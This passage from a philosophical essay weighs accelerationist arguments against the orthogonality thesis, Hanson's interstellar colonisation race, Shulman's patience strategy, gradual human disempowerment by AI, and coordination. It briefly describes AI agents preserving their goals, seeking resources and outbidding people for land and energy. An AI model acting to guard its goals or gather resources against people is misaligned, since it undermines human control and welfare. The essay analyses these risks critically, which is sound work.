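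Human tastes give him some support. Sweet food helped our ancestors survive, and we now enjoy it for its own sake, even when it is bad for us. Similarly, a machine that often benefits from gathering resources might come to seek them whether or not they served any further goal, and selection among rival agents might favour such machines.

Bostrom argues, on the contrary, that an agent that wants paperclips will usually try to keep that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it came to want intelligence or energy instead. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. His argument also assumes that the agent has a clear goal and enough control over itself to protect that goal, and we don't know how well future systems will fit this description. Land may therefore be right about what some machines will come to want.

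But this would not show that they were right to want it. We value friendship and music, which may also have begun as aids to survival, because of what they are like for us now. If we learned that music had never helped anyone survive, we would have no reason to stop listening to it. So even if all our final values began as means, it doesn't follow that whatever is most useful has the best claim to be a final value.

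People sympathetic to Land answer that growing intelligence is special because it can create new values, while a universe full of paperclips is dead. They may well be right to prefer growing intelligence to paperclips. But if intelligence matters because of the values it creates, it is again a means, and we have to ask whether those values are good. An intelligence that devised new kinds of torture would also be creating something new. This view also doesn't support maximising energy, since a better program can make a computer more intelligent while using less electricity.

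### Would intelligent agents agree about what is good?

Moral realists, who think moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, have a different objection to the orthogonality thesis. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover those facts, just as it would the facts of physics, and act on them. Armstrong mentions András Kornai, who builds on Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect one another's freedom and well-being, and Mark Waser, who thinks AI systems that begin with some mild constraints will tend towards certain moral systems.

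Bostrom replies that the thesis is compatible with moral realism, because an agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever ability is needed to understand moral facts. He discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it, but he says the man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

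Petersen thinks this reply depends on too sharp a line between means and ends. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is very vague. A designer would have to settle whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips in a world with no paper left. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so the machine would have to work some of them out. Petersen thinks it would do so by reasoning about its final goal and looking for the version that best fits its other goals and beliefs. People do this too when they try to decide what they want from life.

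Petersen argues that seeking coherence could lead a machine towards ethics. The man who ignores Tuesdays would cancel his operation when Tuesday came, so he would have to work against his future self by arranging for someone to drag him there. A coherent agent has to take its future self's goals into account, and Petersen hopes to extend this concern to other agents.

This is a serious argument, and it shows that the paperclip goal is more complicated than the usual story suggests. But coherence may not be enough to make a goal moral. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. A machine could also decide whether staples and tiny clips count as paperclips without considering whether paperclips matter more than people.

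Even if Petersen and the moral realists are right, their views do not support an energy standard. Intelligent agents would all want energy whether or not it was good in itself, so their agreement would not be evidence that it was. For example, a surgeon and a torturer may both need electricity, and we can explain why without assuming that either has noticed anything good about electricity itself.

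## Will competition for resources produce what is valuable?

An accelerationist who accepts that energy isn't good in itself can still argue that whoever wins the contest for energy might be conscious, intelligent and worth having in the universe, so we could let the contest run and expect good lives as a by-product. The argument's only moral premise is that conscious, flourishing minds are good, which most people accept. The rest depends on a forecast about who will win.

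### Zombies

In philosophy, a "zombie" is a being that behaves intelligently but experiences nothing. A galaxy of zombies might capture a great deal of energy and build marvellous things, but none of it would matter to them. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says this is no cause for worry, because zombies will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage compared to conscious/higher-level forms of intelligence".

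The *Notes* support this only with another assertion, that consciousness is "a natural limit of intelligence" which minds reach once they are large and complex enough. If so, zombies would be less intelligent than their conscious rivals and might well lose to them. But the *Notes* give no evidence for this, and thermodynamics has nothing to do with whether a system has experiences. In using the phrase "conscious/higher-level", the *Notes* assume that the two go together.

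A better argument comes from evolution. Humans are conscious and have outcompeted most of their rivals, and it would be surprising if consciousness hadn't helped. But a feature can be useful in one design and unnecessary in another. Heart muscle has to beat to move blood, but surgeons now implant pumps with a rotor that pushes blood in a continuous stream, and many patients who have one have no pulse that a nurse can feel. Consciousness may likewise be how brains do certain kinds of thinking that machines do without it. Nobody knows, because scientists don't agree on what makes a system conscious.

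If consciousness uses extra energy, then unconscious systems that do the same work have an advantage in competing for resources. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined minds running on computers that find it more efficient to hand over one task after another to specialised programs, much as a company outsources its payroll. Eventually such programs might do everything, and perhaps none of them would be conscious. The resulting society, which Bostrom later called a "Disneyland without children", would be far more productive than ours but contain nobody who benefited.

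Even if the winners are conscious, their lives could be terrible. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition might give digital minds more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. Either could keep them working. Chickens are a discouraging example. They have done very well in the competition for grain and land because people like to eat them. More than 20 billion are alive at any time, far more than any species of wild bird, and most live in crowded sheds.

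### Half a per cent a year

Even a small cost can matter if competition lasts long enough. Suppose two lineages, which might be families, companies or civilisations, start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its growth on things it enjoys, such as music and holidays, and grows by 4.5 per cent. After *t* years, the first has (1.05/1.045)^*t* times as much as the second:

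| Years | First lineage has grown | Second lineage has grown | First lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130-fold | 82-fold | 62% |
| 500 | 39-billion-fold | 3.6-billion-fold | 92% |
| 960 | 2 × 10²⁰-fold | 2 × 10¹⁸-fold | 99% |

After about 960 years, the lineage that never enjoys anything holds 99 per cent of the resources. This would take about 9,600 years if the other lineage spent only a hundredth of its growth on enjoyment. The same calculation favours consciousness if conscious minds are more efficient. If a conscious lineage grew by 5 per cent a year and a zombie lineage by 4.5 per cent, the zombies would hold 1 per cent of the resources after about 960 years.

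The second lineage has about two billion billion times what it started with, and it has had 960 years of music. If its property is secure, it may not care that its neighbour owns more. But a 1 per cent share may be dangerous if the neighbour can take what it wants by force, or outbid everyone for things in fixed supply, such as land.

Growth like this can't continue for 960 years anyway, at least if "resources" means power. If each lineage started with half of humanity's present energy use, together they would need the sun's entire output after about 640 years. To keep growing, they would then have to travel to other stars. Even if they spread at almost the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow only with the cube of time, so after a thousand years of travel it would be growing by 0.3 per cent a year. From then on, success would depend mainly on reaching new stars first.

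So the outcome depends on whether consciousness and enjoyment use extra resources or save them, whether the slower lineage can keep what it has, and how long the competition lasts. The *Notes* assume that consciousness and enjoyment save resources, and don't discuss what would happen if this were wrong.

### The race to the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out what such a race might be like. He imagined colonists who settle at a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other stars. He assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. He also assumed that colonies have varied goals and act independently, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

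Under these assumptions, the colonists at the front are those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. Anyone who stops to enjoy a star falls behind. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson writes that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others".

The race would also be extremely wasteful. At the very front, on average only one of all the seeds launched from each star would survive to settle another, so nearly everything the colonists build there would be lost on the way. They would therefore give up many ordinary seeds for one tougher seed. Suppose dust destroys the same fraction of seeds in every light-year, and only one ordinary seed in a trillion would survive the journey. If a tougher seed could travel twice as far with the same chance of survival, one in a million would survive this journey, so each would be worth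 a million ordinary seeds.

Hanson compares the process to a "wildfire" that burns the easy fuel and moves on. Colonists who fell behind would mostly share their ancestors' preferences, so they would rush to catch up with the front instead of building lasting civilisations. He doesn't consider whether they would be happy or even conscious, but if they were, it would be because these traits made them faster or at least didn't slow them down.

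Hanson presents his assumptions as reasonable but not the only reasonable ones. Wei Dai, a fellow member of an online mailing list, asked him whether the pressure would apply only at the borders, leaving the interior of each region fairly untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson replied that he doubted the interior would stay untouched for long, but that someone would need to work out a model to be sure.

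The number of generations matters too. Hanson's colonists make many short journeys, and each new settlement gives selection another chance to favour the fastest. In *Space races*, colonists use limited resources to cross long distances in few generations, so competition within a civilisation might lead to different strategies from those in Hanson's model.

### Grow now, enjoy later

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced technology, has argued that colonists with good values could keep up by expanding as fast as anyone else and spending resources on happy lives only when there was nowhere left to expand. In the example of the two lineages, the music lovers would reinvest everything for 960 years, still hold half the resources, and then use them to put on a very large number of concerts.

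A probe that settles other stars already has to carry a vast store of technical information, so storing the plan to create good lives at the end would add almost nothing. Shulman suggests that it might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at the speed of light. The race has to end because the universe is expanding, and galaxies more than some billions of light-years away are already out of reach. Even this small delay would eventually be decisive if there were unlimited new territory.

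Hanson accepted that this could work but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. People who save all their lives sometimes find they can't bring themselves to spend, and a lineage that had only expanded for a billion years might have forgotten why it was expanding. Shulman answers that computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their goals needn't drift the way living things' goals do. This seems right for a machine built to keep its goals, but it is less reassuring about a society whose members can change their minds, or one that has to keep spending everything on defence after the race is over.

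Patience may also be harmful. If the workers who build the probes are conscious and miserable, billions of years of expansion could contain a great deal of suffering before the good lives begin.

Shulman's argument is the best reason to think that competition needn't destroy what we care about. But it doesn't help the accelerationist much, because colonists who wanted only to expand would do just as well. If both kinds of colonist can expand at nearly the same speed, competition favors neither, and the outcome depends on what the colonists valued when they set out.

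### When nobody needs people

Similar pressures could affect people on Earth much sooner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of it. Businesses need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights.

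If AI systems could do nearly all this work more cheaply, these reasons would weaken. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to rivals that didn't. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less to fear from a strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and are often less responsive to their citizens. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or any machine rebelling.

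They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, like the lineage with 1 per cent. In *absolute disempowerment*, total output could keep rising, but people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, a town's data centre might buy the electricity that its hospital needs, without serving any human customer.

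Secure property might prevent the worse outcome, since people who owned shares in the AI companies could live on the dividends. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough and cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But those landowners generally kept their houses and much of their money, so the example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. Most people also own far less than those landowners did, so secure property might protect them less.

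In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them. They form unions, vote, riot and change their minds, and such conflicts have often altered the course of a technology. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found its oil, and it has remained one. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and redistribution, and they worry that each remedy moves the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, for instance, people depend on a government that no longer needs them. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people's cooperation.

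### When cooperation wins

An accelerationist can reply that competition often rewards cooperation and care. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that natural selection often supports welfare, though only indirectly. Pleasure in eating keeps animals nourished, and affection helps them work together. In markets, a shop that cheats its customers tends to lose them.

In a standard example from game theory, two traders each gain 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose your partner starts honestly and then copies whatever you did last time. This strategy, called "tit for tat", won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another deal after each one, you can expect to gain a total of 30 by staying honest, but only 14 by always cheating. If the chance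 is 20 per cent, you can expect to gain more by always cheating, 5.25 compared with 3.75.

Cooperation benefits a competitor when its partner will return and can retaliate. A factory owner who expects to need the same workers next year has a reason to treat them well, but that reason disappears if machines replace them. Farmers have no such reason to treat chickens well, because chickens have nothing to bargain with.

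The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, made a similar argument about whole civilisations. They thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons, leaving only peaceful ones to settle the galaxy. This may be true of civilisations that fight their neighbours, but a colonist racing towards an empty star needn't fight anyone. The argument therefore doesn't rule out peaceful colonists who care only about expansion.

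Bostrom also considered whether apparently wasteful pleasures might help those who enjoy them compete. A peacock's tail shows that he is healthy enough to carry it, and human wit and dancing may have begun as similar advertisements. If so, the lineage that devotes resources to music might attract better partners and grow faster than its rival. But digital minds might be able to prove their abilities with fewer resources, such as by letting others inspect their code.

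### Calling off the race

If competition can't be relied on to produce good lives, people could try to restrain it. Suppose a law required both lineages to spend a tenth of their growth on things they enjoy. Both would grow by 4.5 per cent a year, and each would keep half the resources forever. But almost everyone would have to obey the law. If a group with just 1 per cent of the resources evaded it and grew by 5 per cent a year, that group would have half after about 960 years and 99 per cent after about 1,900.

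Hanson (2008) also thinks coordination is crucial. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales living things compete with little restraint. Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements between states, or defences so good that a community could ignore its rivals. He argues that it is hard to see how people could choose their future without at least one of these. If each condition had a 50 per cent chance of failing if the ones before it have failed, the chance that all three fail would be 12.5 per cent. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, but you would have to be very confident about at least one condition to dismiss the danger.

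He adds that a world government strong enough to stop harmful competition could also make cruel or mistaken values permanent. O'Neill and colleagues propose more modest changes, including caps on resource use and an economy designed to provide enough for everyone instead of endless growth. Caps would slow competition for resources wherever governments enforced them, but a country that refused to join might gain an advantage.

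Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from each acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and win fights over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, was driven out or died. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. An accelerationist can point out that farming eventually made hospitals and orchestras possible, and many of us are glad it happened. But competition favoured farming for thousands of years before hospitals existed, and would have favoured it just as strongly if they had never been built.
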